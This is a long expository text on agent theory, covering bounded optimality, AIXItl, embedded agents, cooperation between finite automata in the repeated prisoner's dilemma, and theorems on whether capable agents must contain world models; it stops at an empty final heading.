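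"Purely quantum" here means without collapse or decoherence. In decoherence, contact with the surroundings leaves a quantum system in one of a stable set of states, as happens to everyday objects. Without decoherence, an agent faces unknown quantum states, and by the no-cloning theorem, no operation can copy them all perfectly.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that a machine copies the state |0⟩ to give |00⟩, and copies |1⟩ to give |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so if the machine receives the mixture α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce

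α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

Two proper copies of the mixture would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are equal only if α or β is 0, in which case the state wasn't a mixture.

The agents that Adlam and colleagues describe copy information from the environment to build a world model, then copy that model once for each action. A purely quantum agent can't make either kind of copy when the state is unknown. It could take a state out of the environment instead of copying it, but a model of something that is no longer there is little help in deciding how to act.

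They then suppose that the environment happens to contain unlimited identical copies of the state. The agent can now try action 1 on one copy and action 2 on another, but it still has to compare the results and carry out the better action. It needs an operation that performs action 1 whenever only action 1 succeeded, and action 2 whenever only action 2 did. Because the operation is linear, mixed results generally lead to a mixture of both actions, and the agent fails to choose. This proof uses one trial per action and requires a perfect choice, so on its own it doesn't rule out an agent that runs many trials and nearly always chooses correctly.

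Adlam and colleagues say that a purely quantum system can perform a single fixed calculation on its input exactly, because doing so requires no copies. If they are right, reactive agents are possible in a purely quantum world but utility-based agents aren't. That would be a difference in kind, unlike the difference between a table and a planner, which is in how much memory and time each needs.

This argument may not matter much for ordinary agents. It depends on defining deliberation as work on several copies of a model, and it applies only where decoherence is absent. Adlam and colleagues accept that agents are possible in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because decoherence within each world makes copying possible. A cleaning robot is large and warm, so it can copy its record of the two rooms as often as it needs to, and memory and time are still the limits on its planning.

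## Choosing the best program once compute is bounded

Limits on memory and time rule out most agent functions for a physical agent, but they still leave its designer a vast number of programs to choose from. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better in the environments it faces. Russell and Subramanian write the best program as

l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, **E**)

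where l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of the agent function that l implements on M.

Bounded optimality selects the best program that the machine can run, whereas perfect rationality selects the best agent function, which may be one that no program can compute in time. At least one best program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. The definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because delays already affect performance. For example, a chess program that takes too long to choose its moves loses on time, and that loss lowers its score like any other.

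Wooldridge's version, in the slides for *Intelligent Agents*, maximizes expected utility over AG_m, the set of agents that a designer can implement on machine m. His agents are functions, but maximizing over programs gives the same highest expected utility because two programs with the same agent function have the same value.

### Optimising each decision instead

Another way to account for the resources that thinking uses is to optimise each act of thinking. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximisation of expected utility, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, which also takes into account the resources used in deliberation. Russell and Subramanian call type II metalevel rationality. A chess program thinks by expanding positions in the tree of possible moves. A metalevel-rational program would expand whichever positions led it to the best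 move it could find within the time limit.

But deciding which positions to expand is also a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. If the program makes that decision while its clock is running, it has less time left to choose its move. Adding another level to decide how long that decision should take creates the same problem, because the new level also uses time.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this by optimising the whole program instead of single decisions. The best program may contain a crude rule for when to stop searching, even if the rule stops too early on some moves, because a more careful rule would use up time on every move. The two standards coincide if the designer is building the agent for a single decision in a single situation. (Calculative rationality, which requires only that a program would eventually find the right action, ignores delay altogether.)

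### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their definition with a simple machine. It has a few decision procedures, each of which takes a fixed time to recommend an action. Each procedure also has a known quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. At the deadline, or when the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

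In their example, a quick procedure has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a middle one has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and a slow one has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The table gives the value of four programs, counting 0 when no procedure has finished by the deadline.

| Program | Deadline at 3 s | At 6 s | At 8 s | Any time from 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
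| Middle only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the best procedure that finishes in time, because running a quicker one first can only cause delay. That procedure is the quick one for a deadline of 3 seconds, the middle one for 6 seconds and the slow one for 8 seconds.

In the last column, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, and the agent receives a warning percept when the deadline arrives. If the machine runs all three procedures in order, the quick one finishes after 2 seconds and the middle one after 7. The slow one would finish at 14 seconds, which is after the latest possible deadline. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.5 ×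 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No program does better, but the middle procedure alone does equally well. They tie only because each procedure's quality is a tenth of its run time in seconds. Running the quick procedure first provides an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds that the middle one needs, but delays the answer of quality 0.5 by 2 seconds, and these effects cancel. If the quick procedure took 1 second instead of 2, running it before the middle one would be worth 0.30, while no single procedure would be worth more than 0.25.

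We can interpret the quick procedure as a reactive rule and the slow one as deliberation, though Russell and Subramanian treat procedures as black boxes, and a slow procedure might be a large network with no lookahead. Under this interpretation, whether a reactive or a deliberating program is better depends on the bound. With a deadline of 3 seconds, the reactive rule is best. On a machine three times as fast, the slow procedure takes 2.3 seconds and deliberation becomes best, even though the environment and the utility function haven't changed. If the deadline is uncertain, the best program may do both, with a reactive answer ready in case deliberation runs out of time.

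The best program also depends on the kind of time pressure. Suppose there is no deadline, but each second of run time carries a penalty of c. The best program is then the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its total penalty. With these three procedures, the slow one is best whenever c is below 0.1. Above 0.1, every procedure's penalty exceeds its gain in quality. A short deadline can therefore make the quick procedure the only useful one, but a constant penalty per second never makes it the single best choice.

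With more procedures, a designer can't compare every list. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal list runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, but 40 procedures still give about a trillion such lists. Their method builds up the best list step by step. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any list whose last procedure is i and which finishes at time t. Then

S(i, t) = max_k [ S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − q_k)(1 − P(t)) ]

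where k is the procedure before i, tᵢ is the run time of i, q is quality and P(t) is the probability that the deadline comes by time t. Finishing i raises the quality of the answer from q_k to qᵢ, but only if the deadline hasn't come yet. In the example, the quick procedure is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and adding the middle one gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives 0.25 again. The work grows with n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total run time, so 40 procedures are no trouble.

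### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried this method on a simulated machine that sorts letters into bins by zip code. The machine must sort each letter before the next one arrives, and arrival times are unpredictable. It can choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40. A network that runs for time t reads the zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), so longer runs are more accurate, but the improvement soon becomes tiny. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time.

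They compared the bounded-optimal sequence of networks with three simpler designs: the best single network, the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, and the network that finishes before the next letter 90% of the time. All four could reject a letter if no network had finished.

The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better with the same hardware and no extra computation. When letters came slowly, the sequence did better mainly because it rejected fewer of them, since a short network had usually finished before a long one ran out of time. When letters came quickly, a few short networks were better than one longer one. Making the gaps between letters more irregular, with the same average, hardly affected the sequence but increased its lead over the best single network.

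The 7% gain depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed, so it isn't a reliable estimate for real mail. The result about irregular gaps seems more likely to carry over, because it depends only on having an answer ready early and improving it later.

They also considered a designer who has to learn the procedures from examples. If each learned procedure's quality is within ε of the best possible for its run time, and the designer's estimates of quality are wrong by at most δ, the program built from these procedures falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. For example, if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

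### Allowing for a faster machine

The strict definition is sensitive to small details, since a program can lose its title to another that saves a single instruction. Computer scientists avoid this problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar with asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

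V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here V* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M with k times the speed or k times the memory. A program meets the definition if there is some k, the same for every n, that makes it do at least as well on kM as any rival does on M. For ordinary problems, where a program only has to find a correct answer quickly, this is equivalent to the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

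A single program can meet this weaker standard for all the deadlines and time costs in a family, even if the designer doesn't know in advance which will apply. To build it, the designer finds a good program for a deadline of 1 second, another for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and runs them in that order. In the example, the program for 1 second does nothing, those for 2 and 4 seconds both run the quick procedure, and the one for 8 seconds runs the slow procedure. On a machine four times as fast, the quick procedure first finishes after 0.5 seconds and the slow one after 2.75, compared with 2 and 7 seconds when each runs alone on the original machine. At every moment, the answer is therefore at least as good as the one either procedure would have given on the original machine.

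The factor of four comes from doubling the deadline each time. For any time t, the next deadline in the series is less than 2t, and running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than 4t in total. The universal program also needs a stopping condition. A warning percept at the deadline is enough, and if delay lowers utility at a steady rate, the designer can set a level of quality at which the program stops searching.

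But allowing a constant factor can hide the difference that mattered with the 3-second deadline. The slow procedure scores 0 on the original machine. It still passes the asymptotic test with k = 3, because it scores 0.7 on a machine three times as fast, and no procedure scores more than 0.2 on the original machine. Passing the test doesn't help an agent that has to act on the original machine.

The asymptotic standard does separate lookup tables from short rules. Suppose complexity is the number of steps the cleaner works, and its score for each horizon is an average over the ways dirt might fall. The rule that crosses after ten steps needs the same few bytes at every horizon, while the size of a full table multiplies with each added step. However large k is, the table eventually outgrows memory, so it fails the test.

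### AIXI with limits on length and time

AIXI is much further than the slow procedure from anything a machine can run. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI isn't limit computable, which means no program can produce a series of guesses at its actions that always settles on the right ones, even if nobody needs to know when the guesses have settled. They also proved that a version of AIXI that comes within any chosen ε of the highest expected reward is limit computable. This is a large improvement in theory, but an agent that has to act can't wait for its guesses to settle.

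Hutter's AIXItl, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computation steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. AIXItl runs the programs and performs the action with the highest estimate. To avoid choosing a program because its estimate is too high, it first searches for proofs that programs never overestimate their reward, and admits only those with a proof. Hutter shows that, in a formal ordering of intelligence based on such estimates, AIXItl ranks at least as high as any agent within the limits l and t.

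AIXItl itself exceeds those limits. It needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per action because it runs about 2ˡ programs. With l = 100, which is only about 13 bytes, a computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if each program took a single step. Yudkowsky describes the requirement as "an unphysically large finite computer rather than an infinite hypercomputer".

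AIXItl doesn't solve the problem of bounded optimality, which is to find the best program for a given machine. If the machine can run programs of length l for time t, AIXItl would need one about 2ˡ times as fast. By comparison, the universal program for unknown deadlines needs a machine only four times as fast.

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring combine the bounded set of programs with AIXI's range of environments, then put the agent inside its environment in stages. The first stage only limits the agent's computation and memory. At each time step, the agent outputs an action and the program it will run at the next step. That program may be the same one with a new percept written into it, or a thoroughly rewritten one. The best initial program therefore has to choose good successors as well as good actions within the same limits.

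In the second stage, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it gets. An agent can therefore predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI and AIXItl can't do this even in principle, because their models treat the agent's program as separate from the world. An outside machine with unlimited power still runs the code, so an agent could have more computing power than its world contains.

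The third stage removes this outside machine and has the environment compute the agent as well. The value of a history of agent states is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [ γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

where πₜ is the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, ρ is the probability that the environment produces those contents, u is utility and γₜ is a discount weight. The sum runs over the possible πₜ. There is no separate term for actions, because whatever the agent does is already part of what the environment computes. The designer chooses only π₁, the initial program, so as to maximise its value.

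Orseau and Ring limit the length of the initial program, but they no longer need a time limit because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. They need the length limit because nothing in the environment restricts what the designer can write before the first step, so the best initial program might be infinitely long. They interpret the limit as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to use. After the first step, the limit no longer applies, and the agent can grow or shrink as the environment allows.

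Orseau and Ring give an example set in the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is on or off and changes according to fixed rules about its neighbours. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a pattern, its "heart", and utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. That agent might have to learn how gliders move and avoid them, but a plain barrier would be the better agent if it kept the heart intact for longer. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function need not appear anywhere in the best program.

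They acknowledge that nobody can yet solve their equation, partly because people know too little about ρ, the probabilities of the real world. They also accept that, for a narrow task, their framework may be a step backwards from Russell's, because it hides the exchange of percepts and actions that any calculation about the mail sorter depends on.

In *The World Is Bigger!* (December 2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues took up the same idea for agents that learn. Their environment can carry out any computation, and each small part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings, as in the Game of Life. An agent is an automaton that the environment simulates in a finite region. They prove that, under a condition on the region's boundary, such an agent behaves like an ordinary agent with memory in a partially observed environment. They also prove that the agent's capacity can't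 exceed the size of its internal state, so some sequences of percepts and actions are beyond its capacity. This bound follows from the agent being a finite part of a larger world, so no designer has to impose it.

They then propose that an agent should maximise "interactivity":

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, with or without the past as input. The score is high if the future is complex but the past makes it predictable. Since K is generally uncomputable, prediction errors replace it, and the score measures how much an agent reduces its errors by continuing to learn. An agent that maximises this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained a high score, while deep networks with a standard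 nonlinear component collapsed.

A fixed rule may still be the best use of a small machine. An agent that has stopped learning scores zero here almost by definition, because the score measures what learning adds. A cleaner that earns points for dirt is not scored on learning, so if the dirt rate never changes and the designer already knows it, a cleaner with a good fixed rule loses nothing by not learning.

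### Cooperation between small machines

A bound on programs can also change which behaviour is best when agents deal with one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play 100 rounds and can use any strategy, both do best to defect in round 100, since there is no later round to affect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't change what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium of this game, both players defect in all 100 rounds and get 100 points each.

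Abraham Neyman first showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1985) that this can change if the players have to use finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state gives an action, and the current state and the other player's move determine the next state.

In the simplest case, both players use a two-state automaton that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Each gets 300 points. A player with unlimited memory would cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, scoring 99 × 3 + 5 = 302. But an automaton needs 100 states to do this, because it has to count the rounds while its opponent's moves stay the same. With only 99 states, the latest it can first defect is round 99, which gives 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300. Defecting earlier gives less. So if neither player can have more than 99 states,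 cooperating throughout is an equilibrium, and both players score three times what they would without the bound.

According to Neyman's theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, nearly full cooperation remains possible in long games even if both automata have at least as many states as there are rounds, provided that the limit on one automaton's states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. An automaton of that size could count to the end, so the proofs have to use up its states some other way. Usually, they have the players begin with a long, complicated pattern of moves and punish any mistake. Following the pattern takes so many states that too few remain for counting.

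Neyman stresses in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that this explains cooperation without giving up strict utility maximisation. The players maximise utility by choosing automata. Each automaton follows fixed rules and predicts nothing, so the players' best programs in the example are reactive agents. Russell and Subramanian count the theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a bound on memory instead of speed. One difference is that each automaton is best only given the other player's automaton.

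### Whether anyone can find the best program

Finding the best program for a task may be harder than doing the task. Russell and Subramanian, for example, say they have not yet identified the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. In Orseau and Ring's version of the problem, the best program is computable because it has to run within the limits, but no algorithm can work out in general which program it is.

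This objection would be decisive only if the agent had to do the searching itself. A designer can search before the agent starts, just as someone could solve the Bellman equation before switching the cleaner on. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, rely on this when they apply bounded optimality to psychology. A researcher specifies a person's mental machinery, a utility function and the environment to which the person has adapted, then works out the best program for that machinery and compares its behaviour with what people do. Lewis and colleagues treat this optimisation as a tool for the theorist and don't claim that people do it in their heads.

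In a simple case, a person has to say whether a faint signal is present. Sensory noise limits the machine, the possible programs are thresholds for saying yes, and the rewards and penalties for right and wrong answers supply the utility function. The best program is the threshold with the highest expected utility, and a person could reach it through practice without any calculation. People may also have adapted to a different environment from the one in which researchers test them. Forgetting looks like a fault in a memory test, but it may be the best policy when old information becomes less and less likely to be useful.

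The reply works for an agent with a separate designer. It doesn't help an agent that has to improve its program while it acts, because the search then uses the agent's own time. Designers are also bounded, and all the exact solutions above concern machines simple enough to analyse on paper. For anything more complicated, bounded optimality mostly defines what a designer is looking for. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of good designs to be "rather arcane" and learning to play a large part in finding them.

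### A standard tied to one machine

A program that is best on one machine may be poor on another, so bounded optimality gives no single answer to what an ideal agent would do. This seems acceptable, since every physical agent runs on a particular machine. AIXI, the unbounded standard, also depends on a choice of machine, because it gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. Changing that machine alters the lengths by at most a constant, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that nobody has settled which universal machine to use.

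Some results also hold when the type of machine changes. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma* (2010) gives one player a finite automaton and the other a perceptron, which adds up weighted facts about past moves and compares the total with a threshold. Each kind of machine can follow some strategies that the other can't, but with suitable limits on their complexity, cooperation in almost every round is still an equilibrium.

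A more serious difficulty is that a careless choice of machine makes the standard empty, because any program is bounded-optimal on a machine that can run nothing else. A broken thermostat that never turns the heating on would qualify if its "machine" included the break, much as it maximised a utility function that someone had made up to fit it. To avoid this, the designer or observer has to specify the machine from facts about the hardware, such as its speed and memory, before looking at what the agent does. If the thermostat's circuit could also run a program that heats cold rooms, then a program that never turns the heating on is not the best one for that circuit.

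## What good behaviour from a bounded program says about its structure

Bounded optimality ranks programs by how well they perform, regardless of their internal structure. But a limit on memory rules out lookup tables over long horizons, so a small program that performs well over a long horizon can't be a lookup table. How much more its size and performance imply about its structure is an open problem. The central question is whether a small program that performs well in many environments has to look ahead.

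### The agent-structure problem

In 2019, agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* gives the question its usual name and adds that the structure people have in mind usually involves some kind of search. Garrabrant suggested an architecture in which a program has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that its model predicts will lead to the goal.

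A giant lookup table can copy such a program over a finite horizon without searching, but Garrabrant holds that it is not a direct counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture. Somebody has to fill in the table, and the only way to find the right entries may be to search for them with an agent-like program. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, since picking out the good one may take the same search. In his longer version of the claim, the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention.

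The compiled cleaner fits this longer version because its designer did the calculation. The Sphex wasp also fits if evolution counts as a search, and Garrabrant wants a definition broad enough to include evolution. But the conclusion may then no longer be about the program. Knowing that someone worked out the number 3 doesn't help an observer predict that the cleaner will ignore a change in the dirt rate. It is also easy to make the claim true by definition, for example by calling behaviour agent-like only if no other architecture can produce it. Garrabrant mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to the original question.

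Most of the later work is about the program itself, because structure matters for predicting behaviour. *Behavior versus structure* points out that a system that acts like an agent on the inputs someone has tried may not do so on others. Its internal structure determines what it does on every input.

### The parts of a possible theorem

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, listed what a theorem about the program would need. The setting is the usual loop of percepts and actions, with the program outside its environment. The theorem would describe the programs that survive a series of filters, using four ingredients:

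- An environment class, meaning all the worlds that each program has to face. It should be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, a program that kept to the left-hand wall would always get out, and it clearly isn't an agent in any interesting sense.
- A performance threshold. Each program runs in every environment for T steps and gets one overall score. Only programs within ε of the ideal score survive.
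- A limit ℓ on the length of the program, which removes giant tables.
- A degree of agent structure, s. On a scale from 0 to 1, a lookup table might have 0, and an ideal agent, with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values, would have 1.

The hope is to find a function g that gives the least structure a surviving program can have:

s(program) ≥ g(T, ε, ℓ)

Someone could then use a trained network's size, how long it ran and how well it did to calculate how agent-like it must be inside. The inequality holds trivially if g is 0 everywhere, so the interesting claim is that g approaches 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and ℓ falls.

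The length limit can't fall too far, because very short programs can't do well at difficult tasks. Altair therefore keeps it at or above the length of some program that is an agent. A required score that kept rising would also eventually rule out every program, because only finitely many results are possible in T steps. Measuring the shortfall from the ideal score avoids this problem.

Altair says outright that this is not yet a conjecture. Nobody has defined s, and most of the other parts have only a type (a specification of their inputs and outputs), so there is nothing yet to prove or refute. Altair expects some version to be true, but allows that a family of programs might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting.

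The cleaner example shows that g depends heavily on the environment class. A short counting rule that makes no predictions is optimal in the cleaner's two rooms, so g would have to be about 0 for a class containing only that environment. A class with many dirt rates, floor plans and scoring rules would be much harder to handle with a short list of rules.

Limiting only the program's length also favours planners, which can be short but too slow to be practical. Adding a deadline to the filters might favour programs that store more and search less. A theorem without a time limit could therefore be true but have little bearing on agents that have to act on time.

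### How small a lookup table can be

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives an exact answer to one part of this research programme. It considers a black box that takes in and outputs strings. Some lookup table matches any finite record of the box's behaviour, but if an observer knows the length of the program in the box, enough correct answers can show that the program is too short to contain such a table.

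Harwood defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of each input and output and searches the list for a match. The table may be compressed by giving each distinct string a short codeword and using separate code to translate between codewords and strings. If the i-th distinct string fills nᵢ of the table's N input and output cells and has a codeword of lᵢ bits, the table takes up Σ nᵢlᵢ bits.

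The codewords can't all be short. The program has to recognise where each one ends, and the Kraft–McMillan inequality states what this requires:

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

A 1-bit codeword uses up half of this allowance, and a 10-bit codeword uses about a thousandth. The shortest table uses all of it, so the sum is exactly 1. (This treats lengths as if they could be fractions of a bit, which can only make the bound lower.) Minimising the total under that condition with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for such problems, makes nᵢ the same multiple of 2^(−lᵢ) for every string. Adding up over all the strings shows that the multiple is N. So 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/N, which gives lᵢ = log₂(N/nᵢ), and the smallest possible table has

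L = Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) bits.

A string that fills a quarter of the cells gets 2 bits, while one that appears once gets log₂ N.

In Harwood's example, a box with a 10,000-bit program seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a lookup table with N cells needs at least L = N log₂ N bits. After 501 correct answers, the table would have 1,002 cells and need at least 9,989 bits, which would still fit. After 502, it would need at least 10,011 bits, so the program can't be a table. An observer who also knew how much space the translating and searching code takes could rule out a table after fewer answers. The 502 correct answers don't prove that the program adds zeros to every possible string, since it might compute some other function that gives the same outputs for those 502 inputs.

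The result depends on storing the inputs. The 84-row table for three steps of cleaning doesn't have to store them, because the program can put the histories in a fixed order and calculate which row to read. Its rows take up 168 bits. For 84 different histories and four equally common actions, Harwood's formula gives a bound of 84 × log₂ 168 + 84 × log₂ 8, or 873 bits. If the code for reading the rows took less than about 700 bits, the program would fall below this bound, although nearly everyone would call it a lookup table. An observer would need more tests to rule out such a table.

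A commenter on Harwood's post raised a related case, in which the program first uses a simple calculation to convert the input to a row number in a table. Harwood agreed that ruling out a table anywhere inside a program depends on how many distinct outputs the program has. The cleaner has only four actions, so this test would exclude almost nothing.

Another commenter objected that tables and computation lie on a spectrum. A program might be able to check an answer but have no method for finding one, so it tries every possibility. Or it might divide x by some number and look up the remainder in a table. Harwood accepts that there are hybrids but thinks the distinction still holds. An observer can point to the row for each input in a table, even after the table is compressed. A program that calculates a remainder and then uses a small table has no row for each input, and it may be shorter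 than the bound because it reflects something about the function.

A further objection was that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, so the difference should not matter. Harwood replied that a finite table must fail on some input if there are more possible inputs than rows. Two programs that agree on every test may therefore behave differently on other inputs. This reply is good for the strings example, where the number of possible inputs is unlimited, but weaker for an agent with a short fixed horizon, whose table can be complete.

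The commenter also said that knowing which algorithm a program uses is almost always more important than knowing whether it is a table. This seems right for comparing reactive and utility-based agents, because the three-line cleaning rule isn't a lookup table but still doesn't look ahead. Harwood calls the result a very weak selection theorem. A selection theorem describes the structure that remains after selecting for some behaviour, and this one rules out only one kind of reactive agent.

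### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an experimenter can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

The setting is an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. The agent has at least two actions, the transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent's function takes a goal as an extra input and always gives the same action for the same history and goal. The simplest goals are to be in certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

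The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or maximises anything.

In this procedure, an experimenter gives the agent a series of either-or goals and observes its first action for each. Suppose the experimenter wants to know what happens when the cleaner that can see both rooms waits in A while both are clean. A hit means that dirt then falls in A but not in B, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The agent's goal is either to go Left first and then get at most k hits in 100 tries, or to go Right first and then get more than k hits.

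The first move doesn't affect the tries, because the cleaner can always return to A and wait until both rooms are clean. It only commits the cleaner to one half of the goal, so a perfect agent makes the move that goes with the more likely half.

| k | Chance of at most k hits | Chance of more than k hits | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.5% | 70.5% | Right |
| 4 | 48.2% | 51.8% | Right |
| 5 | 66.1% | 33.9% | Left |

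The cleaner switches at k = 5, which gives an estimate of 5/100, or 0.05. With δ = 0.1 it could make either move at k = 4, because 48.2% is more than nine tenths of 51.8%. The estimate would then be 0.04 or 0.05. The experimenter recovers the whole table of probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and result.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ of a probability p satisfies

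|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with a hundred tries has depth 201, because each try has two sub-goals and the first move adds one more. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.022. That is nearly half of the true value here, so an agent can meet the competence condition while knowing the probabilities of rare events only roughly. But for any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards 0 as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails at very long goals must have accurate information about its environment, provided its success rate stays above a fixed share of the best possible one.

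The theorem is strong largely because the agent must commit itself with its first action, before it has seen a single try, so the information must already be in the agent function. An agent that started with no information and learned the dirt rate by observation would fail the condition at first, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Older results prove less than people often think. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is famous for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that such a controller acts deterministically, which is also true of a controller that always does the same thing. Savage's theorem derives an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but those beliefs needn't match the real environment.

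### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals all concern the next step, even optimal choices put no bound on the probability that a given action leads to a given state. For each set of target states, such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead there immediately. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with every value from 0 to 1.

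The choices still show an observer which action is best, but not how good it is. If the cleaner picks Suck when asked to make room A clean at the next step, no other action is more likely to succeed. Someone who wants only the best immediate action can store just that, as the three-line rule does with its instruction to suck in a dirty room.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of different depths. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for the most trained agents and goals of depth 200 or more.

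Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition. The procedure still worked as long as the average failure rate was low. This matters because few real agents would be competent at every goal.

But these agents were effectively utility-based, because each learned an explicit world model from its experience and used it to choose. The procedure was given only the choices, so recovering the model was a fair test of the procedure, but it didn't test whether agents without an explicit model come to contain one. For the least experienced agents, deeper goals hardly reduced the error (it was still 0.155 at depth 600), presumably because the procedure was accurately recovering a wrong model.

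### Random choices and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the cleaner could toss a coin for its first move on every either-or goal and always have at least half of the best possible chance, so its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the experimenter looks for the point at which Left becomes more likely than Right. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With 100 tries and δ = 0.1, the error in the cleaner's example can be as large as 0.042 instead of 0.022.

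The same bound holds if the agent can't fully observe its environment, and even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals, which refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blind cleaner that moves at random will eventually wait in A with both rooms clean a hundred times, without knowing it. Only its first move requires knowledge, and that move still depends on the dirt rate.

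This makes the extension less surprising and less relevant to ordinary agents, which usually have some reason to hurry. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. If the goals referred to percepts instead of states, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its world.

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent has to handle. In the original proof, a single goal can combine a huge number of sequences, since five hits can occur in many different orders in 100 tries. The new proof uses goals with only two sequences each, such as one hit straight away or s misses in a row. A perfect cleaner prefers the misses up to s = 62 and the single hit from s = 63. This places the probability between about 4.7% and 4.8%, a much narrower range than the hundred tries gave. For long goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead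 of 1/√n.

### Whether the agent uses the model

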